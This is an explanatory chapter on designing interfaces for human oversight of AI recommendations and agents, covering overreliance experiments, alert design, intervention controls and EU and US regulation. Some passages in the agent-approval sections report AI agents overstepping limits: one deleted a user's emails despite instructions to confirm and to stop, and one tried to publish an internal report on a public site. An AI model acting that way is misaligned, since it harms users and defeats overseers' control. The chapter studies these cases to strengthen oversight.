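Besides using forcing designs, which make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking, a designer can make the recommendation easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked.

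In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions, the AI also drew its path, which crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

The drawn path reduced overreliance only in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took much more effort to solve than the small and medium ones. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, left, up, right", led to more overreliance than the drawing. They worked no better than showing the answer alone, presumably because people had to trace every step themselves.

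In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the earlier vehicle experiment, in which people checked more when the stakes were higher.

These results show that explanations can work without forcing people to think, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake and recognising a wall takes no expertise. The dissertation *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment whose results seem to conflict with these. Two hundred people read short biographies and chose each person's profession with AI help. Explanations based on features of the text reduced overreliance on the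 AI when decisions were easy, but became less effective as the decisions got harder.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is how a task's difficulty affects checking the AI's answer. A larger maze is harder to solve, but following a path drawn through it is still fairly easy. When a biography is ambiguous, highlighting the words that influenced the AI does not show which profession they indicate, so the reader can judge the explanation only if she already has a good idea of the answer.

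The first line of a layered explanation has to show something the supervisor can check, such as the test result on which a diagnosis depends. A general phrase like the "reduction of overstaffing" in the nurse-scheduling study gives her no reason to open the next layer. Explanations on request had a similar problem in the vehicle experiments, where about a quarter of the students who could click for details never did.

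### Evidence for and against

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the for-and-against design, which he calls "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller worries that a recommendation fixes attention on one possibility, so the person accepts or rejects it without properly considering the others. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes an evaluative tool for skin images that shows the evidence for and against each type of skin cancer.

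The tool calculates the "weight of evidence". If *h* is a diagnosis and *x* a finding, then

weight = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

A positive weight supports the diagnosis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of cancerous lung nodules have a spiky edge, compared with 15% of harmless ones. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. If 5% of cancerous nodules contain calcium, compared with 25% of harmless ones, calcium has a weight of about −1.6. A nodule with both features has a total of −0.2, slightly against cancer. (These figures are invented, and adding the weights assumes that the two features are independent of each other among cancerous nodules and among harmless ones.)

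The weights, like the likelihood ratios that some aids display, don't account for how common the diagnosis is, so the screen should also show the starting probability.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with 302 people who predicted whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

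| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for all three prices overrelied on the AI much less. Underreliance increased by a smaller amount, and the time they took did not differ significantly. Their stated probabilities were also somewhat more accurate. Hiding the answer while showing its evidence worked badly, because people struggled to interpret the evidence and often ignored it.

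Evaluative AI does not protect people when the evidence itself is misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price. In a follow-up experiment, where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose the wrong price for that house.

However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against. The 2025 vehicle experiment that removed the recommendation but kept the system's calculations also found no benefit. Removing the recommendation may simply give people more material to skim.

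The model in the house-price experiment was also wrong about half the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. Compared with showing the recommendation, the evidence display reduced agreement by about 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and by 7 points when it was right. If those rates held for a more accurate model, the evidence display would cause more errors than it prevented once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold may be lower, since someone who disagrees with a wrong answer can pick another wrong one.

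The same calculation for choosing the ingredient in the meal experiment gives an accuracy of about 79%. Many systems that hospitals would consider buying are more accurate than that. For such systems, both approaches make sense mainly where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Miller also acknowledges that recommendations may remain the best approach for some uses, such as making decisions at scale.

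### Supporting the whole decision

Zhang objects to building the interface around a finished recommendation at all. The supervisor had no part in producing it, so in addition to her existing task, she has to work backwards from the answer to decide whether it fits the case. If the recommendation is wrong, she has spent time reviewing it and still has to solve the problem.

Practice does not seem to reduce overreliance. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people worked through 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance increased over time in both groups, so tiredness from a long session probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Most experiments on forcing designs are short (the one with meals took about 15 minutes), and people may get used to those designs too.

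Zhang's alternative, "process-oriented support", helps with the difficult parts of a task while the person works towards her own answer. For example, one research team redesigned a sepsis tool to suggest laboratory tests that would reduce uncertainty, instead of stating whether the patient has sepsis. A recommendation can still appear near the end, when the person has a plan to compare it with.

The main example comes from aviation, where pilots sometimes have to divert to another airport because of a medical emergency, a technical fault or bad weather. Zhang and co-workers discussed two designs with eight professional pilots and learned that the decision starts long before the emergency. During a normal flight, pilots keep track of nearby airports and always have a second plan. They said they would not trust an AI blindly but also did not want to question its advice case by case.

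One of the designs, Local Hints, stays on the screen throughout the flight. It lists nearby airports with their flight times, runways and weather, and marks possible problems with icons. Clicking an icon shows the reason, such as a storm on the route. In an emergency, the pilots enter what has happened and the system updates its hints. For instance, heavy traffic matters less in a medical emergency, because the pilots can declare an emergency.

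The team then tested four versions of a diversion tool with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. One gave recommendations during the emergency, one gave continuous hints, one combined the two, and one showed the airport data without any AI. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover the best airport but did not account for the heavy traffic there.

Significantly more pilots chose Hanover, which the AI wrongly favored, with the recommendations than with the plain data. Pilots with continuous hints, with or without recommendations, did better than those with recommendations alone but were more likely to choose Hanover than pilots who had no AI. There were only about eight pilots per version, so the size of the improvement from hints is very uncertain.

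Pilots in the simulator did not decide faster with recommendations alone than with continuous hints, because they spent the time they saved on reviewing the recommendation. This weakens the objection that working through a decision takes too long when it is urgent. The combined version was faster in one scenario, where the pilots had already made a plan during normal flight and the recommendation confirmed it.

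This answers the objection only for tasks with a quiet period before the emergency. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly stalls because of ice has no time to develop a plan, and neither does a physician whose patient arrives unconscious. Even in the simulator, pilots tended to go back to judging the AI's answer when something interrupted the transition from normal flight to the emergency. Zhang also accepts that ordinary recommendations may work well for easy decisions. When there is no time to prepare, the interface should show a clear proposal and provide a quick way to stop or change it.

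### A radiologist's reading list

Suppose a radiologist has 60 chest X-rays to read, and software checks each one for lung nodules. It makes two mistakes. For patient A, it reports a nodule where a rib crosses a blood vessel. For patient B, it misses a small nodule behind the heart. The software's answer currently appears as soon as she opens an image.

If she has to decide first, she reads each image and enters her finding before the software's answer appears, so an "all clear" for patient B can't cut her search short. If she finds the nodule, though, she may still change her mind when the software disagrees, as many people did in the diabetes study. If entering a finding takes ten seconds, the list takes ten minutes longer. She may also be less likely to accept the software's answer when it is right. Le and colleagues cite studies of X-ray reading in which radiologists who decided first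 were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

With an evaluative display, she selects a suspicious spot and compares the evidence for cancer, an old scar and overlapping structures. This could help with patient A, because the line of the rib continues through the spot, which is evidence of an overlap. She gets no help with patient B unless she has already noticed the nodule. Spending thirty seconds reading the evidence for every image would add half an hour, but it would add only five minutes if just ten images contain a suspicious spot.

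Process-oriented support would start before she opens the image. The software could find each patient's earlier X-rays, line them up with the new one and list relevant history, such as smoking or previous surgery. She might then see that patient B's spot was not there two years ago and that patient A's has looked the same for a decade. This could save time if she now searches for the old images herself. It helps much less with a patient who has no earlier X-rays, and a badly aligned image could make an old spot look new.

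The department could combine all three by showing her earlier images for every patient, the evidence display for suspicious spots, and the software's answer only after she has drafted her report. She would have the most help with the images that need it. But the software's answer would agree with a correct report 58 times out of 60, so after a few weeks she might stop reading it carefully.

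## Alerts, deadlines and the controls for stepping in

Many supervisors can't spend an extra minute on a difficult case, as the radiologist can, because the recommended action takes effect at a fixed time unless they stop it. The interface then has to leave them enough time to read the recommendation, check it and step in if needed.

### A time budget

Imagine a control room where the software announces that it will close a valve in 60 seconds.

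| Step | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 5 s | 55 s |
| Read the recommendation and its rationale | 15 s | 40 s |
| Verify it against the instruments | 25 s | 15 s |
| Stop or change the action | 10 s | 5 s |

If the rationale takes ten seconds longer to read, the operator finishes after 65 seconds, five seconds after the valve has closed. The longer text may explain the recommendation better, but it makes her too late to intervene.

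At about four words a second, a supervisor can read 60 words in 15 seconds, including the recommendation, and another 20 words in the five spare seconds. A designer who wants to add more has to save time elsewhere, and speeding up verification is usually the best way. If the pressure reading that could refute the recommendation appears next to it instead of on another screen, verifying might take 15 seconds instead of 25.

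Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied how much detail an explanation should contain. They explained an AI agent's reward function, the formula that scores how desirable each situation is, by grouping situations with similar scores. If *X* is the full description of a situation, *Y* its score and *Z* the simplified explanation, their method looks for the *Z* that maximises

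*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β*I*(*X*; *Z*),

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards an explanation for preserving the score, and the second penalises it for complexity. A larger β produces coarser groups. In the experiments, which used two different tasks, more complex explanations went with a higher workload, and more accurate ones with better understanding. The link with understanding held on both measures of it in one task, but on only one measure in the other. A designer could raise β when time is short, but the formula contains no deadline, so someone would still have to time real readers.

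Average times are also a poor basis for choosing the lead time. The steps in the table add up to 55 seconds. If that is an average and the standard deviation is ten seconds, an operator will miss the 60-second deadline about 31% of the time. To give her enough time in 95% of cases, the software would have to announce the action about 71 seconds ahead.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. If the software acts anyway, an operator who was on the phone has in effect approved the action. If it waits, a busy operator causes a delay, which may be dangerous. A pause button can help with both problems. An operator might notice the message after five seconds, press the button two seconds later, and then read and verify without a deadline, provided the valve can safely stay open.

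### Advice under time pressure

Deadlines also change how people use advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, 28 participants made assessments with AI advice, with and without time pressure. An index of their reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their average confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63). The index doesn't measure whether relying more on the AI made their assessments worse.

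*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports a small loss of accuracy. People under time pressure made poorer use of both right and wrong advice. Participants who stood to lose money took 40% longer to make their first decision and 10% longer to consider the advice, but this barely changed how appropriately they relied on it.

A rationale can save time by replacing a check. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, students could verify the advice with a calculator, but using it carried a small penalty. Those who saw more of the system's reasoning used the calculator less and, unlike the others, did not take longer over high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the control room, this would free some of the 25 seconds allowed for verification, but the operator would be safer only if the rationale let her find the errors the instruments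 would have revealed.

### When to ask for a check

Another way to save time is to request a check only when it is likely to be worth the effort. Let *p* be the confidence in the recommendation, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *C* the cost of checking. The expected loss without a check is (1 − *p*)*L*. Since a check prevents a share *d* of that loss, it is worthwhile when

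(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *C*/(*dL*).

With *L* = 1,000, *C* = 20 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 1 − 20/500, or 96%, so the system should ask for a check whenever its confidence is below that. The threshold depends heavily on these three values.

| Loss from an error | Chance that a check catches it | Ask for a check below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% |
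| 100 | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 50% | Never |

A single confidence threshold for all actions is a bad design. At 90% confidence, software should require a supervisor's approval before deleting a customer database but can rename a temporary file without it.

The rule fails when the system overstates its confidence. If the system states 97% for recommendations that are right only 85% of the time, the rule will not trigger a check. A check would prevent an average loss of 0.15 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 75 at a cost of 20, so each omitted check means an average net loss of 55. The rule also hides the problem, because nobody examines recommendations above the threshold. A hospital that uses such a rule should also check a random sample of high-confidence recommendations to see whether the stated confidence matches how often they are right.

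As the second row of the table shows, the formula leads to fewer checks if a persuasive rationale or a tired supervisor reduces *d* from 50% to 10%, even though errors are as common and as harmful as before. Checks that rarely catch anything do waste time, but it is usually better to improve them than to do fewer. The formula also leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to reject a correct recommendation. If that happens with probability *f* and causes a loss *M*, the expected loss from checking rises from *C* to *C* + *pfM*.

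When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *When Should Users Check?* that such tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. In a preliminary study with eight people, seven disliked waiting until the end to confirm the result. Being able to interrupt at any time didn't solve the problem for most of them, because they still didn't know when to look.

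Zhou and colleagues developed a model that chooses when to ask, based on how long people take to confirm progress, find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the work. A simplified version shows the trade-off. If a check takes *c* seconds, a step takes *t* seconds, and each step goes wrong with probability *q*, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

*k* = √(2*c*/*qt*).

With 30 seconds for a check, 30 seconds for a step and a 4% chance of error, *k* is about seven. In a 30-step task, checking after every step would add about 16 minutes, and checking only at the end about seven. Checking every six steps would add four and a half. (These figures assume that each check finds the first error and that the agent then redoes the work correctly.)

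In the main experiment, 48 people supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

### Why people dismiss alerts

An alert is a request for a check, and the number of requests depends mainly on how rare the event is. Take 1,000 cases, of which ten are true events. A system that detects 90% of true events and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases will produce

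10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.05 = 9 + 49.5,

or about 58 alerts. Only nine of them are real, which is 15%, although the system sounds accurate when a supplier quotes the 90% and the 5%.

Someone who works with this system quickly learns to dismiss its alerts, because dismissing one unread saves time immediately and is harmless about 85% of the time. The chance that ten alerts in a row are all false is 19%, so long runs of false alarms are common. Someone who dismisses a real alert may not find out for hours, and may never connect the outcome with the alert. Repetition also contributes, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on security warnings in which people paid less attention after repeated exposure.

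A less sensitive system can therefore catch more events in practice. In the next table, the shares of alerts examined are assumptions.

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| True events detected, of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms | 50 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 29% |
| Share of alerts the supervisor examines | 50% | 80% |
| True events she examines | 4.5 | 6.4 |

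The stricter setting misses one more event but leads her to examine about two more. It helps only if people read alerts more carefully when there are fewer of them, which a hospital would have to measure. Graded alarms are another option, because they help her choose which alerts to examine without silencing the others.

### Five ways to step in

A supervisor who finds an error needs a way to act on it. Each control requires different information.

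| Control | Example | What the display has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | A physician declines a recommended drug. | What happens instead, and whether the system may propose the drug again |
| Edit | She halves the dose. | The expected effect of the new dose, and any checks that the system has not repeated |
| Pause | An operator holds a valve open. | What has stopped, what is still running, and when the action will resume |
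| Take over | A pilot flies the aircraft by hand. | The current state, what the automation was about to do, and who now controls what |
| Reverse | An administrator restores a deleted file. | Which effects she can still undo, and until when |

Rejecting a recommendation is often quickest, but may leave a patient without treatment. Editing keeps the useful part of a recommendation, but the original rationale and confidence figure no longer apply to the edited version, so a screen that still shows "92%" next to the physician's own dose is misleading. Taking over requires the most preparation, because the supervisor has to understand a process she wasn't running. Reversing removes the deadline but works only for some actions. The supervisor can restore a file from a backup, for example, but can't recall an email that someone has read.

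The controls also have to work when the software misbehaves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Because a typed instruction is only more text for a language model to process, a reliable pause button has to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

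Herrmann (2025) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that designers should treat stepping in as a function in its own right. Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than usual, to mean a temporary change after which the system resumes its normal work. For example, a truck's brake assistant can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the assistant for a set time, then reactivate it and signal that it was working again.

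A timed pause differs from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down completely. Restarting after a shutdown can be slow and expensive, so people hesitate to press the button, and a doubtful process continues. They are much less reluctant to use a control that takes little effort to use and is easy to undo. However, resuming automatically is risky if the reason for the pause still applies when the time runs out, so the display should count down and offer an extension.

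Herrmann orders interventions in six levels by the amount of planning they require:

1. Interrupt the system, or reject its decision.
2. Take control for a while, or change the decision.
3. Change the data, thresholds or rules behind the current decision.
4. Make such a change as an experiment, to see what happens.
5. Make a change that will affect future cases.
6. Change several connected processes, allowing for side effects.

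A plant operator who receives a warning about a failing pump could ignore it (level 1). She could also raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations (level 3), then test whether the new threshold would still have caught earlier failures (level 4). The higher levels take more thought, so they don't suit an operator who has only five seconds to spare.

Herrmann also wants the interface to record each intervention and the reason for it. If drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change the assistant. Managers also have to support interventions, because employees who expect to be blamed may be afraid to reject a recommendation. These proposals are sensible, but they come from theory and examples. Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies have established the requirements and that no complete interface of this kind exists yet.

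### Forced and voluntary handoffs

Automation can also take over work from a person who has too much to do, either by suggesting the handoff and waiting for consent or by taking the task without asking. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 24 US Army aviators.

The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. They responded to warning lights, set radios, kept a moving circle on a target and pumped fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload and could take over any task, performing it about as well as a beginner. With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest giving up a task and green to suggest taking it back. With forced handoffs, the program reassigned the tasks itself, and the aviators could not overrule it.

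The researchers also varied the display. The transparent version had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, and let the aviators adjust some settings. The opaque version had only the switches. Each aviator did a ten-minute session with every combination. The simulation froze at intervals while the aviators answered questions about what was happening (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection).

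| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved comprehension and performance on the radio task. The aviators also spent less time watching the fuel task while the program ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust, although answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

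Part of the gain in comprehension may be trivial, because one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and someone who had switched the automation on or off herself is likely to know. The forced version also gave people no control over the automation, so the study doesn't show how they would cope with a system that acts first but lets them reverse the action.

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays during demanding phases of flight because they conclude that transparency increased workload and harmed multitasking and projection. Their averages do not support this conclusion well. Multitasking efficiency and projection were both higher with the transparent display, and self-rated workload hardly differed. Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, mainly when handoffs were forced. The study is therefore better evidence for asking pilots' consent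 before a handoff than for hiding information from them.

### Sepsis warnings

Hospital software that warns of sepsis must detect a rare event and alert busy staff. If the 1,000 cases in the alert example are patients and each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend almost ten hours on alerts to examine nine patients with sepsis, or about 65 minutes for each of the nine.

Fewer of the alerts are useful if staff have already recognised some of these patients. If they are already treating six of the nine, the 58 alerts lead them to only three new patients, or about one for every 20 alerts. The detection rate is 90% either way, so it is a poor measure of how much an alert helps. Software can reduce the burden by suppressing alerts for patients already being treated for sepsis, and by not repeating an alert until something has changed.

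A physician usually has longer than 60 seconds, but she has to fit the alert between other patients. The first line could show what changed and when, such as a fall in blood pressure since noon, because she can verify that at the bedside. If she is waiting for a blood test, pausing the alert until the result arrives suits her better than having to treat the patient or dismiss the alert. The screen should then show when the alert will return and who will receive it if her shift has ended. She can only partly reverse a treatment, since stopping an antibiotic doesn't undo an allergic reaction to it.

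The best-known earlier deployment is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its evaluation found that patients had lower mortality when a clinician confirmed their alert promptly than when confirmation was delayed. This supports a fast response, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the alert from other differences, because clinicians may respond fastest to patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise, or on wards with more staff.

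### Conflicts between aircraft

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and software can recommend a turn or a change of height when two paths conflict. MAHALO, a European research project, studied two properties of this advice, its similarity to the controller's own way of resolving conflicts and the amount of reasoning shown on the display. Controllers may verify familiar advice more quickly, but its familiarity may also lead them to accept it too readily.

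In a hypothetical conflict, two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same height, 80 nautical miles apart, each at 480 knots. The distance between them shrinks by 16 miles a minute, leaving about 4.7 minutes before they are less than five miles apart. The software recommends that one turn right by ten degrees.

If the aircraft turns when the distance is *D*, and the turn is θ degrees, the two will pass each other at a distance of

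*D* × sin(θ/2).

A ten-degree turn made immediately gives a margin of about seven miles. After 85 seconds, it gives only five. If the radio call and the pilot's reply take 20 seconds, the controller has to decide within 65 seconds, although the conflict itself is more than four minutes away. (The calculation ignores wind and the time needed to complete the turn.)

The display should therefore show when the advice expires as well as when the conflict will occur. If the controller hasn't acted before the advice expires, the software has to replace it with a larger turn and make the change obvious so that she doesn't read out the old advice. To check the advice, she needs to see the predicted distance between the two aircraft and whether the turn creates a conflict with a third.

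She may prefer a change of height. If she edits the recommendation, the software should recalculate the paths before she speaks to the pilot. A more automated system could send the instruction itself unless she vetoes it in time. The aviator study gives some reason to prefer asking for consent, though its participants were not controlling traffic. If the system only allows a veto, a controller busy with another conflict approves the turn by not responding. Reversing it later requires a second instruction, and by then the aircraft are closer together.

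### Approving a software agent's actions

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Approval rates are weak evidence of how carefully people review an AI's requests. If only one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99%, and a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

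Anthropic published these figures to support its own alternative, a second program that reviews commands and blocks risky ones. In the same experiment, that program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a developer would. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to approving requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

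With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 20, the checking rule gives a threshold of about 85% for people who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and 60% for those who catch 5%. A designer could respond by asking less often, making errors easier to catch, or limiting the damage errors can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm, but notes that each new capability requires more configuration.

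Errors are hard to catch partly because approval requests show too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most display a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, are much rarer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script it runs could do anything, and the request doesn't show the script's contents. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports the paper analyses. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

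Standing rules can reduce the number of requests. Yan tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, and a second left the review to a model. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

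The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20.1 percentage points, than people who approved each action. The people with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, and people had explicitly approved 133 of them. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say which feature caused the difference. The result does show that reducing the number of requests won't necessarily make people examine them more carefully.

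Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend making clearer what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. For example, an approval request could show that a command will delete 340 files, 12 of which have no backup. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "approve" 20 times may just be tired.

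Their other recommendation concerns the reject button. A developer who refuses an action may object only to that command, or to the goal behind it. Anthropic describes a case in which its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A developer who rejected only that command could soon get a request to publish the report somewhere else. An interface with separate buttons for "not this command" and "do not share this report outside the company" would let her refuse all such requests at once.

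## What the law requires and how to test an interface

European law will soon require suppliers of many AI systems to build in some of these controls. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, policing and access to essential services. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider and the organisation that uses it a deployer.

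### Interpretable outputs and human oversight

Article 13 in the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measure used, and the circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which would help a physician whose patients differ from the average.

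Providers have to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". On a plain reading, they don't have to attach a rationale to every recommendation, and a well-documented confidence figure might be enough. The instructions also give the accuracy of the system alone, so a hospital that reads "95% accurate" still doesn't know how often its physicians will catch the 5% of outputs that are wrong.

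Article 14 in the European Commission's text requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives a possible test for each.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | The share of planted faults she reports |
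| Remain aware of automation bias | How often wrong advice draws her away from a right answer |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether she can say what "70%" on the screen refers to |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The share of overrides she completes before the deadline |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The time from pressing "stop" to reaching that state |

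The second duty is the weakest, because a provider can make someone aware of automation bias without reducing it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard this duty is to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. A provider could easily claim compliance by adding a banner reminding staff that the AI can be wrong. In the experiment with city photographs, a warning made far more people notice the AI's overconfidence but hardly improved their decisions.

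Providers can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, so a provider could leave a hospital to arrange training or second opinions. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, softened a separate duty on training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers and deployers previously had to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

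For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person catches 70% of false matches and they err independently, together they catch 91%. But two people who read the same persuasive rationale will probably make many of the same mistakes, so together they could catch much closer to 70%.

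### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 in the European Commission's text gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

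When a bank clerk turns down a loan after an AI system recommends refusal, the clerk and the applicant need different explanations. Before deciding, the clerk needs a rationale that would let him notice if the system had misread the applicant's income. Afterwards, the applicant needs to know why the bank refused her and how much weight it gave the recommendation. A bar chart of feature contributions might help the clerk but leave out the bank's own reasons, and a letter to the applicant comes too late to help the clerk.

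The Article 86 right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 would not give a patient a right to an explanation of its advice.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The AI Omnibus postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its date as 2 August 2026. The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is uncertain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

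The Commission published draft guidelines on that classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply will follow. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, having a person involved does not stop a system from being high-risk under the draft. A supplier of decision support therefore cannot avoid the duties by pointing out that a physician makes the final decision.

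Technical standards will supply more of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards on ten subjects, including human oversight (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The work ran late, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed it up (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

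The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so following it does not yet bring any presumption of compliance. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited public comments until 7 October. DIN's table of contents lists separate clauses on the time available to react, on cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time, and on overriding and reversing an output. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it.

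### Clinical decision support in the United States

In the United States, how a program explains its recommendations can affect whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and therefore from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the law. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

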